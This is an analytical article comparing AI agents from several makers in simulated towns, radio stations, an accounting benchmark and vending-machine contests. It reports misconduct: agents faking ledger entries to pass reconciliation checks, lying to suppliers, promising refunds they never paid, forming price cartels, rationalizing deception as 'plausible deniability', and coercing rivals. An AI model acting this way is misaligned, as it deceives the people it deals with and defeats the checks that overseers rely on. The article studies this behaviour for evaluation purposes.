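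The missing format also doesn't explain why o3-mini, after a problem with an order, said it would wait again instead of checking its storage or trying again to restock. Fixing the call would have restarted the simulation's clock, but the agent might then have waited with an empty machine until its money ran out.

Researchers could test this by restarting the run from its last successful call, with a harness that turns each announced action into a real tool call. If the agent soon restocked and resumed trading, the call format would have been the main problem. If it kept waiting, the missing calls would have hidden the same passivity that o3-mini showed in its idle periods. Until then, "fails to call tools" accurately describes one trace but is weak evidence of how o3-mini reacts to setbacks.

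## The same models in simulated towns, radio stations and other businesses

Most of the evidence so far comes from vending machines, and much of it from software written by Andon Labs. If each maker's models break down in their own way, they should break down in the same way on other tasks. Developers have since put models from the same makers in charge of a simulated town, a radio station, a company's accounts and a larger vending network. The published accounts can show whether an agent made threats, gave up or did nothing, but they rarely describe what it was reacting to, so they usually can't show whether it had perceived a failure first.

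### Ten agents in a town

The broadest comparison is *Emergence World*, released in May 2026 by Emergence AI, a company that develops AI agents. It ran five simulated towns of ten agents each. The towns had the same rules, tools, starting conditions and ten roles, including scientist, engineer, conflict mediator and resource strategist. Only the model varied, with one town running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Gemini 3 Flash, one on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, one on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and one on a mixture of models.

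Each agent has goals that suit its role, but the town as a whole has none. Agents gradually lose energy and can regain it only through certain actions, so those that don't act to survive eventually die. Agents can read live news, keep a diary, record their relationships and vote on proposals in the town hall. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents' more than 120 tools include some for punching, intimidating and committing arson, which are in the same group as those for hugging and waving.

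| Town | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents alive on day 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising when the 15-day count ended |
| Mixed models | 352 | Seven of ten agents died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Town collapsed after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All ten agents dead within seven days |

The GPT-5-mini town comes closest to repeating an early pattern. Its agents died because they didn't take the actions needed to survive, somewhat as o3-mini let days pass without restocking its machine. But Emergence AI doesn't describe what the agents did instead. They may have been idle, which would closely resemble o3-mini, or they may have talked and made plans while ignoring their energy. The company also mentions no setback before the inaction, so this doesn't clearly count as stalling.

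The agents' passivity explains the total of two crimes better than their short lives do, since an agent that does little also breaks few rules. Ten agents that live for at most seven days have up to 70 agent-days between them, enough for about 320 crimes at the Gemini town's average rate. The low total is therefore little evidence of whether GPT-5-mini would behave peacefully if it were more active.

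Claude's agents were peaceful and active. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of those votes were in favor, compared with 55% to 85% in the Gemini, Grok and mixed towns. Emergence AI sees the near-unanimity as a sign that Claude's agents were rubber-stamping each other's ideas. Claudius and Seymour Cash, two agents that also ran on the same Claude model, showed a similar lack of dissent in their overnight conversations.

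The legal threats from the early Claude runs did not recur in the town. But those threats followed a missing delivery or an unexplained charge, and the town's ten agents, which agreed about nearly everything, may never have given each other a comparable grievance. The absence of threats is therefore weaker evidence against a Claude pattern than it seems. To find out whether a grievance would lead to threats in the town, the developers would have to introduce one, for example by making an agent's energy disappear without explanation.

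The crime totals also make the Gemini and Grok towns look more different than they were. Gemini's total is almost four times as high, but its town lasted almost four times as long, and both averaged about 46 crimes a day. Gemini's rate probably started lower, since Emergence AI reports a late rise. The company calls this rise "escalation", meaning more crimes, not growing demands after a failure. Gemini's agents kept breaking rules for 15 days, and nothing in the published results suggests that they despaired or gave up.

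### Claude among other models

Agents running on Claude were law-abiding in their own town, but in the mixed town they committed crimes, including theft and intimidation. The model, rules and tools were the same in both towns and only the neighbors differed, so this comparison isolates the effect of the surroundings better than any other in the study.

Emergence AI suggests that the agents learned harmful norms from their neighbors to compete or survive. They may also have retaliated against theft, or acted out of need once food and other resources ran short. The published figures don't separate these explanations. An agent that steals from need would stop if the town had plenty for everyone, but one that copies its neighbors might keep stealing.

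The total number of crimes in the mixed town rose steeply, then levelled off at 352 when seven of the ten agents had died. The company takes the town's intermediate results as a sign that diversity may partly restrain runaway disorder, but three survivors have fewer opportunities for crime and fewer potential victims. Crimes per living agent per day would be a better measure of restraint.

In the episode closest to despair, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after the town's governance and Mira's relationships had broken down. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company's account doesn't name the model behind Mira, so the episode can't be used to judge any maker's models. The software gave Mira a way out, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to keep answering reminders after they declared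 their vending businesses over.

### How far the town results can be trusted

All these figures come from one run per town, which Emergence AI selected as representative. The company ran each version several times and reports that the numbers varied but the overall behavior stayed the same. It doesn't give the number of runs or the range of results, and the study hasn't gone through peer review. The ten agents in a town also aren't ten separate tests of a model, because they react to each other, so one early theft could lead to many more.

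GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are small or fast versions that their makers sell alongside stronger models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 is in the middle of Anthropic's range. Claude's better result may also come partly from greater ability, since an agent that plans well can earn enough energy without stealing.

The list of tools probably raised the totals too, because naming an arson tool among a model's options suggests arson even while the rules prohibit it. Few employers would give an office agent a tool for setting fires. The list can't explain the differences between towns, since every town had the same one.

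Emergence AI draws some broader lessons that its results only partly support. It writes that agent societies reach tipping points at which coordination either emerges fully or collapses. The Grok and Claude towns fit this pattern. The Gemini town was still running despite hundreds of crimes, and three agents survived in the mixed town, so neither fits. The company also suggests that creativity conflicts with stability, because the Gemini town had both the richest social life and the most crime. With so few towns, many other differences between the models could explain this. The company says it is not making causal claims about the models.

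### Five months on the radio

Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) describes four AI models running radio stations without human presenters, a task with no natural stopping point. In May, when the company published the post, the models were Claude Opus 4.7 (Thinking Frequencies), GPT-5.5 (OpenAIR), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Backlink Broadcast) and Grok 4.3 (Grok and Roll Radio).

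Each agent started with $20 and the same instruction to develop a radio personality and make a profit. The instruction included the sentence "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever". The agents bought songs, planned shows, answered listeners' calls, replied to posts on X and kept track of their finances. They could also look for sponsors, and the Gemini station sold a month of advertising to a startup for $45.

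Andon Labs says the Gemini radio station went on air on December 10, so it had been running for about five months when the post appeared on May 13. Andon Labs nevertheless describes the run as half a year, and The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* repeats that length.

The Gemini station went wrong in two different ways. In its first week it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and Andon Labs considered it perhaps the best of the four stations. One morning it introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with a story about George Harrison writing the song in Eric Clapton's garden. But within 96 hours of launch, it was running out of things to say and had begun describing historical disasters. It told listeners about the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, and then played Pitbull and Kesha's "Timber", quoting the line "It's going down".

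The model deliberately paired the song with the cyclone, and its reasoning connected the cyclone to the song's theme of falling trees. A human presenter would probably have seen that the joke was in terrible taste, but the model was still planning its programs and choosing its music. The broadcasts don't fit the definition of despair, because they were about other people's misfortune and the model didn't describe its own position as hopeless.

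On December 17, Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. The new model gradually filled its broadcasts with business jargon such as "structural recalibration" and "high-velocity breakthroughs". It also picked up a catchphrase, "Stay in the manifest", which spread quickly.

| Date | Use of the catchphrase |
|---|---|
| January 6 | First appearance |
| January 10 | 80 times a day, or once every 18 minutes |
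| January 14 | 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes |
| February | In the standard sign-off of nearly every announcement |

Between January 10 and 14, daily uses of the phrase doubled about every two and a half days, roughly as expected if each use made the next more likely, as in the experiments on repeated sentences. Growth had to slow soon afterwards because the agent could say the phrase only when talking between songs. By February, its announcements all had the same structure, with eight show names that rotated by time of day. "The System Pulse" came at 4 a.m. and "The Operational Manifest" at 5 a.m. Flash stayed on the station until April 28, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took over two days later.

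The catchphrase is repetitive like Gemini's coding loops, but it contains no insults or apologies, and no failure seems to have set it off. A Gemini model can therefore loop without expressing despair, which slightly favors treating looping and despair as separate tendencies. The station also weakens the case for treating inflated language as particular to Claude. The "empire" talk in the Claude-run shops came from agents that kept producing text with little new information coming in, and Gemini 3 Flash drifted into similarly empty phrases under similar conditions.

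Less detail is available on the other three stations. According to Shimabukuro (2026), a weak source because ChatGPT helped write it, Claude kept returning to ethics and politics and once tried to take its station off the air. GPT was comparatively restrained. Grok repeatedly fell into loops of poor material and later became so bad that Andon Labs paused its station.

If this account is right, the attempt resembles Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal to continue in the FBI run. Both agents had instructions that gave them no way to finish. But the account includes no accusations or demands, so it is better evidence of a tendency to refuse than of a tendency to escalate. Andon Labs developed both projects, so the resemblance could come partly from how it builds its agents.

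The stations are also harder to compare than runs of a simulation. Each maker had only one station, and each station had its own listeners, who called and posted different things. A station could also run on several of its maker's models in turn, with different results. Backlink Broadcast, the Gemini station, made morbid jokes in December and used jargon in February, so someone who listened in only one of those months could have mistaken what they heard for a general Gemini habit.

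### Invented entries in a company's books

An agent that keeps a company's accounts can change the records used to judge its work, whereas a vending agent can't falsify its sales because the program calculates them. In 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, tested what models would do in that position with a benchmark called AccountingBench. It used a year of financial records from a real software company with revenue in the millions, and a certified accountant supplied the correct results.

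The agent closes the books one month at a time. It sorts each transaction into a category, enters it in the ledger, and then has to pass a reconciliation check, which compares the ledger balance with the bank statement. If the two differ, the agent has to identify the transactions that account for the difference, such as a payment that has not yet cleared.

Suppose the ledger shows $500 more than the bank statement and the agent can't find the reason. An honest agent would keep looking or report the problem. But the agent could instead make the check succeed by entering an unrelated $500 transaction from another month as the explanation. The original mistake would remain, and the books would contain a second one.

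Some of the models invented transactions or used unrelated ones to make the numbers match, according to passages of Penrose's report that readers and team members discuss on frontpage, a news aggregator. One agent complained about the complexity of the errors and wrote "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Claude and Grok especially kept trying until they got past the checks, although their instructions explicitly forbade such tricks. A team member said that stronger wording made the behavior less frequent at first, but that the models eventually ignored it.

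A reader of the report noticed that a few models gave up instead of breaking their instructions, and said he would prefer to work with those. He didn't name them, and there is no basis in the discussion for assuming they were Gemini and OpenAI models, as they were in the vending runs.

Claude did nearly the opposite of what it did in the FBI run. In that run it announced that the business was finished and refused to go on, but here it insisted on going on after it had lost track of the real figures. There are no reports of legal threats or messages in capital letters. Grok also kept going after losing track, so the behavior isn't specific to one company's models. The available tools may explain much of the difference between the two runs. In the FBI run, Sonnet could complain about a charge by email but couldn't correct its bank balance, while an accounting agent can hide a discrepancy with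 one entry.

If one of its tools failed two or three times, Claude tended to abandon it for the rest of the session. In a couple of early runs, it even found and fixed the fault in a program but never ran the program again. This resembles the first mistake in the vending runs, where agents failed to repeat a restocking instruction after the goods had arrived. In both cases, one more attempt would have shown that the obstacle was gone.

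The models' accounting errors grew over time. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's finding that the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month. By later months, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. These figures may understate the errors, because Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted only the most accurate run.

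Full context windows can't fully explain the breakdowns, because in AccountingBench, Penrose cleared the context at the end of every month and let the agent look up its earlier decisions with tools. A false explanation persisted in Vending-Bench because the agent kept reading its own messages, while in AccountingBench it persisted in the ledger. An agent might begin a month with an opening balance that differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000 and have no memory of how the error arose. According to a team member, the models then tended either to do nothing or to make a rough first pass without removing duplicates, which left the next month's books even worse.

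### Twenty machines and no collapse

The AutoVend simulation also involves vending machines, but it uses newer models and another group's software. Shi and colleagues gave each agent 40,000 yuan for its 20 machines and tested five models three times each. All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with. Only two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, come from companies whose models were in the original comparison.

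The two models' activity levels reversed the early pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 22 tool calls a day, more than any other model, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged fewer than six. On average, each machine in Claude's network was completely empty a quarter of the time, so about five machines were empty on a typical day.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Simple rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
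| Tool calls, mean per run | 3,950 | 1,013 | 1,624 |
| Shelf space in use | 88.9% | 32.5% | 64.7% |
| Stock wasted | 0.60% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| Final net assets, yuan | 309,350 | 103,040 | 210,970 |

Some empty shelves are unavoidable, since the first order takes three days to arrive. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had empty machines 1.67% of the time, or three days out of 180. Claude had empty machines 25.2% of the time. Its warehouse often held products that belonged in them, but the agent didn't send anyone to restock them.

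Each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, so Claude may have been saving money. It wasted less stock than any other model, priced its products best by the researchers' measure, and earned the most gross profit for each yuan tied up in stock. These are the results of an overcautious manager. Claude more than doubled its money, and nothing suggests that it had reacted to a failure or stopped trading, so its empty machines don't amount to stalling. A monitor that checked only for empty machines might still have raised an alarm.

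GPT-6.1 Sol's success fits less well with the idea that OpenAI models generally tend to wait. It beat the rule-based program in all three runs, while no other model beat the program even once. GPT-5.6 Sol's high activity in MerchantBench was also evidence against such a tendency. These models could still stall after a serious setback, which neither set of averages would necessarily show.

The failures that Shi and colleagues describe in detail come from models by other makers. Between days 136 and 169 of one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times. It bought 80 more units of a product that had not sold during that period, although 2,158 were already in the warehouse. In another run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to a campus machine just to add four items, one day after the previous visit. The machine had earned 5.14 yuan between the two visits.

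Mistakes like these waste money but are less dramatic than those in the early runs, and they may be hard to notice from one day to the next. Daily growth slowed between the first and last months of trading in 13 of the 15 runs, partly because storage and visit costs mounted. The researchers warn that changing conditions could also have contributed, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents were managing worse.

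### Which patterns return

Of the three early patterns, only inaction reappears in a model from the same maker, and only in one of several OpenAI models. Size could be the real link, since GPT-5-mini and o3-mini are both small models. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are also among their makers' lighter models, and their agents were very active in the same kind of town. A town of GPT-6.1 Sol agents would help show whether size or maker is the better explanation. If they looked after themselves, the problem would probably lie with OpenAI's smaller or older models. If they also died, high activity in a shop would be a poor guide to survival elsewhere.

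Repetition is more widespread than any of the three. It appears in o3-mini's announcements, Gemini's catchphrase, Kimi K3's orders and, according to Shimabukuro, Grok's broadcasts. Its form depends on what the agent can do, so it is easy to mistake for several unrelated habits.

In the table, "recurs" and "does not recur" refer to the early pattern at the top of each column. Grok has none because it was not in the first vending comparison.

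| Setting | Claude: escalation | Gemini: despair | OpenAI: stalling | Grok: no early pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town with one model | Does not recur; no crimes or deaths | Does not recur; 683 crimes | Inaction recurs; cause not known | 183 crimes, collapse in four days |
| Mixed town | Not known; some theft and intimidation | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Radio station | Not reported; one attempt to stop | Does not recur; jargon and a catchphrase | Not reported; restrained | Loops, station paused |
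| Company accounts | Does not recur; forced its way past checks | Not known | Not known | Forced its way past checks |
| Twenty vending machines | Does not recur; cautious, many empty machines | Not tested | Does not recur; most active model | Not tested |

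## Deception and complaints among agents that no longer collapse

Later models usually got much further on the original Vending-Bench than the first nine had. GPT-5 kept selling through 100% of its run and Claude Opus 4 through 99.5%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after both, stopped selling 77.8% of the way through, slightly earlier than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (82.2%).

The top models on Vending-Bench 2 keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, according to Andon Labs' page for the benchmark. This is better evidence that they no longer collapse than the fact that models now routinely get through the full year, as Andon Labs' founders report. An agent needs to do some trading to last the year, since its starting balance covers only 250 daily fees, but one that earned $8,000 and then broke down could still pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten years.

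Weaker models can still fail badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35. We can't tell from this average whether the agent broke down or kept trading at a loss.

The more successful agents keep working when a supplier overcharges them, a customer complains or a rival cuts prices. But many of them also lie, withhold refunds or fix prices.

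### What changed in Vending-Bench 2 and Arena

Axel Backlund told Latent Space that the original simulation's harness no longer resembled the ones developers used and lacked prompt caching, which makes repeated input cheaper to process. The second version fixes both problems. It also makes the business harder to run, although Backlund said the original had not become too easy.

| | Original | Vending-Bench 2 |
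|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 2,000 messages | One simulated year, usually 3,000 to 6,000 messages |
| Score | Cash plus unsold goods | Bank balance only |
| Suppliers | Sell at the price they quote | May overcharge, switch the offer or go out of business |
| Customers | Buy or don't buy | Also write to demand refunds |
| Old text | The harness drops it | The harness compacts it |
| Planning | Notes and databases | Better notes, plus reminders the agent can set |

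Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused its supplier of keeping its money, but in Vending-Bench 2 the same accusation might be correct. The agent has to be suspicious enough to avoid a bad supplier without treating every late delivery as fraud.

Some models trusted suppliers too much. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then learned the company had closed. It also bought soda at $2.40 a can and energy drinks at $6, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. These mistakes cost money but involved no threats, declarations of hopelessness or long idle periods.

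Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. GPT-6 Astra, which led the published results in September 2026, averaged $15,515, roughly a quarter of that.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location for a year. They use the same suppliers, can see what their rivals have in stock, and can email and trade with each other. Each agent gets its own score, so it has reason to help a rival only when doing so also raises that score. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, which leads to price wars and tempts agents to agree to keep prices high.

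In the first simulation, only wholesalers answered emails. In Arena, another agent can accept an offer, reject it, or accept it and then break the agreement.

### How Opus 4.6 earned its $8,017

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged $8,017 on its own. BusinessDay gives $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Andon Labs used to ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search new traces for anything worth publishing. Lukas Petersson recalled that it had never found much before Opus 4.6. In that model's traces, it reported about ten lies, about a hundred instances of price-fixing, and a case where the model exploited a struggling rival. These figures are rough and from memory, but Andon Labs also published examples.

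In one run, a simulated customer asked for a $3.50 refund on a faulty product. In its reasoning, the agent weighed honesty against the expense, wrote that it could "skip the refund entirely since every dollar matters", and acknowledged the risk of bad reviews. It then promised the refund and never paid it.

In its review of the year, the agent later listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, according to a summary by Claude World.

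Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers. It told one that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, but it had also bought from others, and it placed only one more order there. The supplier cut its price by 40%. The agent also claimed to have offers of $0.50 to $0.80 for chips, but no such prices appeared in the simulation's data.

In Arena, it played against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 and recruited all three into a price cartel. In an email quoted by Inc., the agent proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and said GPT-5.2 was already coordinating with it. The price of water rose to $3.00, and the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

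It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers while keeping its cheap ones secret. Months later in the simulation, it denied doing so. When rivals ran short of stock, it sold them KitKats and Snickers at a large markup.

These false statements differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report to the FBI, because Sonnet had apparently lost track of the truth. Opus 4.6 considered paying the refund, decided against it, and promised it anyway. It was pursuing its task the whole time, so a monitor that looked for the signs of breakdown used so far, such as capital letters, empty machines or missing tool calls, would have found nothing wrong.

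### An uneven course through later Claude models

The Claude models that followed did not become steadily more or less honest. Prices, refunds and collusion also changed separately, as the table shows.

| Model | Average balance, Vending-Bench 2 | Dealings with suppliers, customers and rivals | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lies, withheld refunds | Organized cartels |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lies, withheld refunds | Yes |
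| Mythos Preview | Not given | Controlled a rival through its supplies | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Andon Labs found no deception | Yes, but less often |
| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | A lie about a rival quote, a plan to control a rival | Started every cartel in five games |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, almost no refunds | In all six games |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lies, refused refunds | None |

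Petersson considered Opus 4.7 about as aggressive as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests and paid none, while GPT-5.5 paid every refund it was asked for and earned more in Arena.

Claude Mythos Preview was clearly more aggressive than earlier models, according to its system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and risks). In an example discussed in the Latent Space interview, it turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off and dictated the competitor's prices. Petersson recalled that the competitor was probably another Claude model, but the founders added little else because they could discuss only what Anthropic had already published about Mythos Preview.

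#### Less deception and less money

Opus 4.8 interrupted the trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price-fixing than before and no instances of the deception or power-seeking seen in the model's recent predecessors.

The agent reasoned about price-fixing mostly in terms of the rules. The simulation included a tool for reporting unfair behavior, and the agent considered whether a rival might report it for collusion. It decided that the rules didn't forbid coordination, agreed to a rival's proposal, and raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. It later threatened another competitor with a price war, writing that the competitor's business, Eastport, "would bleed out first".

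In another case Opus 4.8 turned down collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that it generally behaved well to avoid bad consequences, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". If Andon Labs is right, Opus 4.8 might behave worse where it expects no punishment. However, a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts, and these are selected quotations.

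Opus 4.8 was also a much worse trader than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership" upgrade. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

The agent often left its machine mostly empty. In Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and kept that price after sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, including "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN".

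This behavior resembles the early failures more than anything in the Opus 4.6 runs does. The agent put a lot of work into rewriting its strategy while its machine was half empty, to little effect. But it kept buying and selling, and Andon Labs does not report it giving up after a perceived failure. When it lost sales, it calmly but mistakenly explained why the price was right.

Memory loss may have contributed. Opus 4.8 earned much more when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", though still less than Opus 4.7. At "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens. These took up space in its context window, so its harness had to compact the conversation more than twice as often. Andon Labs suggests that the agent therefore forgot more.

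#### Fable 5 and "plausible deniability"

Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that some of the earlier conduct had returned. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing distributor with lower prices. It also planned to lock a competitor into a "dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", much as Mythos Preview had done.

Fable 5 played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and started every price cartel in them. Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. (If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten.)

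Fable 5 wrote about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Its emails were also more than twice as likely to propose coordination, so the number of emails doesn't explain the whole difference.

In one run, the agent called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that "could pass as 'market stabilization' with plausible deniability". Andon Labs found more of this rationalization in Fable 5 than in any other model it had tested.

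Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The company speculates that the agent decides which misconduct to refuse based on how easily someone could detect it, not how much harm it would do. Quiet price coordination is harder to spot than a fraudulent claim. But fraud is also more clearly a crime than an exaggerated quote in a negotiation, which could also explain why the agent refused.

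#### Whether misconduct pays

The agents that lied did not always earn more. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 earned a lot and behaved badly, while Opus 4.8 earned less and behaved better. But Fable 5 lied and still finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Arena, and GPT-6 Astra set the highest average balance without a lie that Andon Labs could find.

Refunds are too small to account for much of the difference between models. Across six Arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying more. If both totals cover the same six games, Opus 5 saved about $108 a game, or roughly 1% of its average balance when playing alone.

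Lies to suppliers can be worth more because the agent saves on every unit it buys at the lower price. Opus 4.6 got its 40% discount this way. But agents also get good prices by haggling honestly or finding a cheaper supplier, so a low price doesn't show that an agent lied.

### The price agreement of July 2026

The best-known Arena contest was between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents wrote to each other under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

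A one-cent price difference matters because customers in Arena nearly always buy the cheapest drink. Suppose customers want 300 bottles and always choose the lowest price, and that agents with the same price split the sales equally. The agents' profits would then be as follows.

| Prices | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $65 | $65 | $65 |
| Only Sol charges $2.14 | $192 | $0 | $0 |
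| Sol and Opus 5 charge $2.14 | $96 | $96 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $64 | $64 | $64 |

Sol would nearly triple its profit by breaking the agreement, until another agent responded. Once all three had matched the new price, each would earn only a dollar less than under the agreement. The danger for all of them is that the next agent charges $2.13 and they keep undercutting each other towards $1.50. A real machine holds a limited number of bottles, so Sol couldn't have captured every sale for long, but the incentive to undercut is the same.

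Opus 5 protested to Sol but declined to report it. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked management to penalize Opus 5, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

Management did nothing. TechRepublic reports that every email to management received the same automated reply, which said the report "may or may not be acted upon".

In the 2025 runs, the best-known appeal to authority came from Claude. Here OpenAI's Sol complained, while a Claude model had the chance to and didn't. Sol's appeal otherwise had little in common with the earlier one, since Sol wrote to a real address about a price cut that had happened, and it kept running its business. Sol also made only one request, which doesn't count as escalation.

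Sol may have complained as a tactic, because a penalty for a rival would have helped Sol win. Or it may have treated the agreement as binding on Opus 5 while overlooking its own breach. Outsiders can't read the full reasoning of OpenAI's models, so they have only the emails to judge by.

The story is also misleading about who broke the most agreements. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts would be easier to compare alongside the number of truces each agent entered. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, so it had many opportunities to break agreements.

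Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. It later proposed price floors anyway and suggested dividing up the products so that agents wouldn't compete on the same ones.

Some press accounts confused the models' solo results with their contest results. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished the contest with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the contest.

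### "Almost never" for OpenAI and Gemini

In the Latent Space interview, Petersson said that deception and price-fixing happened many times in Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but that with OpenAI and Gemini models "it almost never happens". He estimated about ten runs per model, each with a very large amount of text. He said older OpenAI models had caused some problems, but he thought OpenAI's models were improving while Anthropic's were getting worse.

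Some of the evidence already fit Petersson's claim poorly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had joined the cartel that Opus 4.6 organized in February. GPT-5.5 also took part in some cartels, although it later refused every invitation in the games with Fable 5. The claim is easier to defend if it refers to agents that start the misconduct, or mainly to lies.

He also pointed out that OpenAI's models might simply be better at hiding what they do. Andon Labs finds many lies by reading a model's reasoning, where it plans to deceive someone. An email proposing a price cartel is visible whatever the reasoning contains, so the comparison between makers should be more reliable for cartels than for lies. Grok's reasoning was hard to read too, so Petersson declined to judge it.

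By September, the differences between makers had become less clear. Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, each in six solo runs and four Arena games against the other two. None joined a cartel, but all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had colluded in every game two months earlier.

The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This definition excludes ordinary memory errors, which are common with prices. It probably misses some lies by models whose reasoning is hidden.

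On day 200 of a solo run, Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a false list of the prices its previous distributor had charged. Every price was 78% to 80% of the real one, so a can of Coca-Cola that had cost about $1.20 appeared as $0.95. This matched the agent's earlier reasoning, which estimated that it had been paying about 1.2 times a benchmark price and set a target of 0.95 times the benchmark, or about 79% of what it had been paying. The agent also wrote that it had bought from the distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks.

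In another run, the same model was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda and had been refused a discount to $1.00. It falsely told a new supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

Grok 4.7 used a similar method. It asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 whether it could match $2.45. Two steps later, Grok told a different supplier that its other wholesaler already charged $2.45. Its notes also included a policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. Andon Labs judged that it misbehaved in more ways than either of the others.

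GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not been charged for and sold products it had promised to withdraw. It averaged $14,428 when running alone and won three of the four Arena games.

These results don't reverse Petersson's comparison, since GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and GPT-5.6 Sol paid far more in refunds than Opus 5. But GPT-6 Sol behaved differently from GPT-6 Astra, and Opus 4.8 from Opus 5, so the results do rule out a simple division in which Claude deceives and OpenAI's models don't. The newest Gemini model in these published contests is Gemini 3 Pro, so the "almost never" claim about Gemini has had no comparable test since.

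### Instructions that reward only profit

Vending-Bench 2's standing instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year. According to BusinessDay, Opus 4.6 was also told to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance. One can object that an agent that skips refunds under these instructions is just following them.

In the simulation, a customer who doesn't get a refund can complain but can't sue, and the host of the interview observed that the program doesn't punish lying. In one run, Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund emails and reasoned that doing so would save money and tokens. A human playing a business game for a prize might do the same without being dishonest at work.

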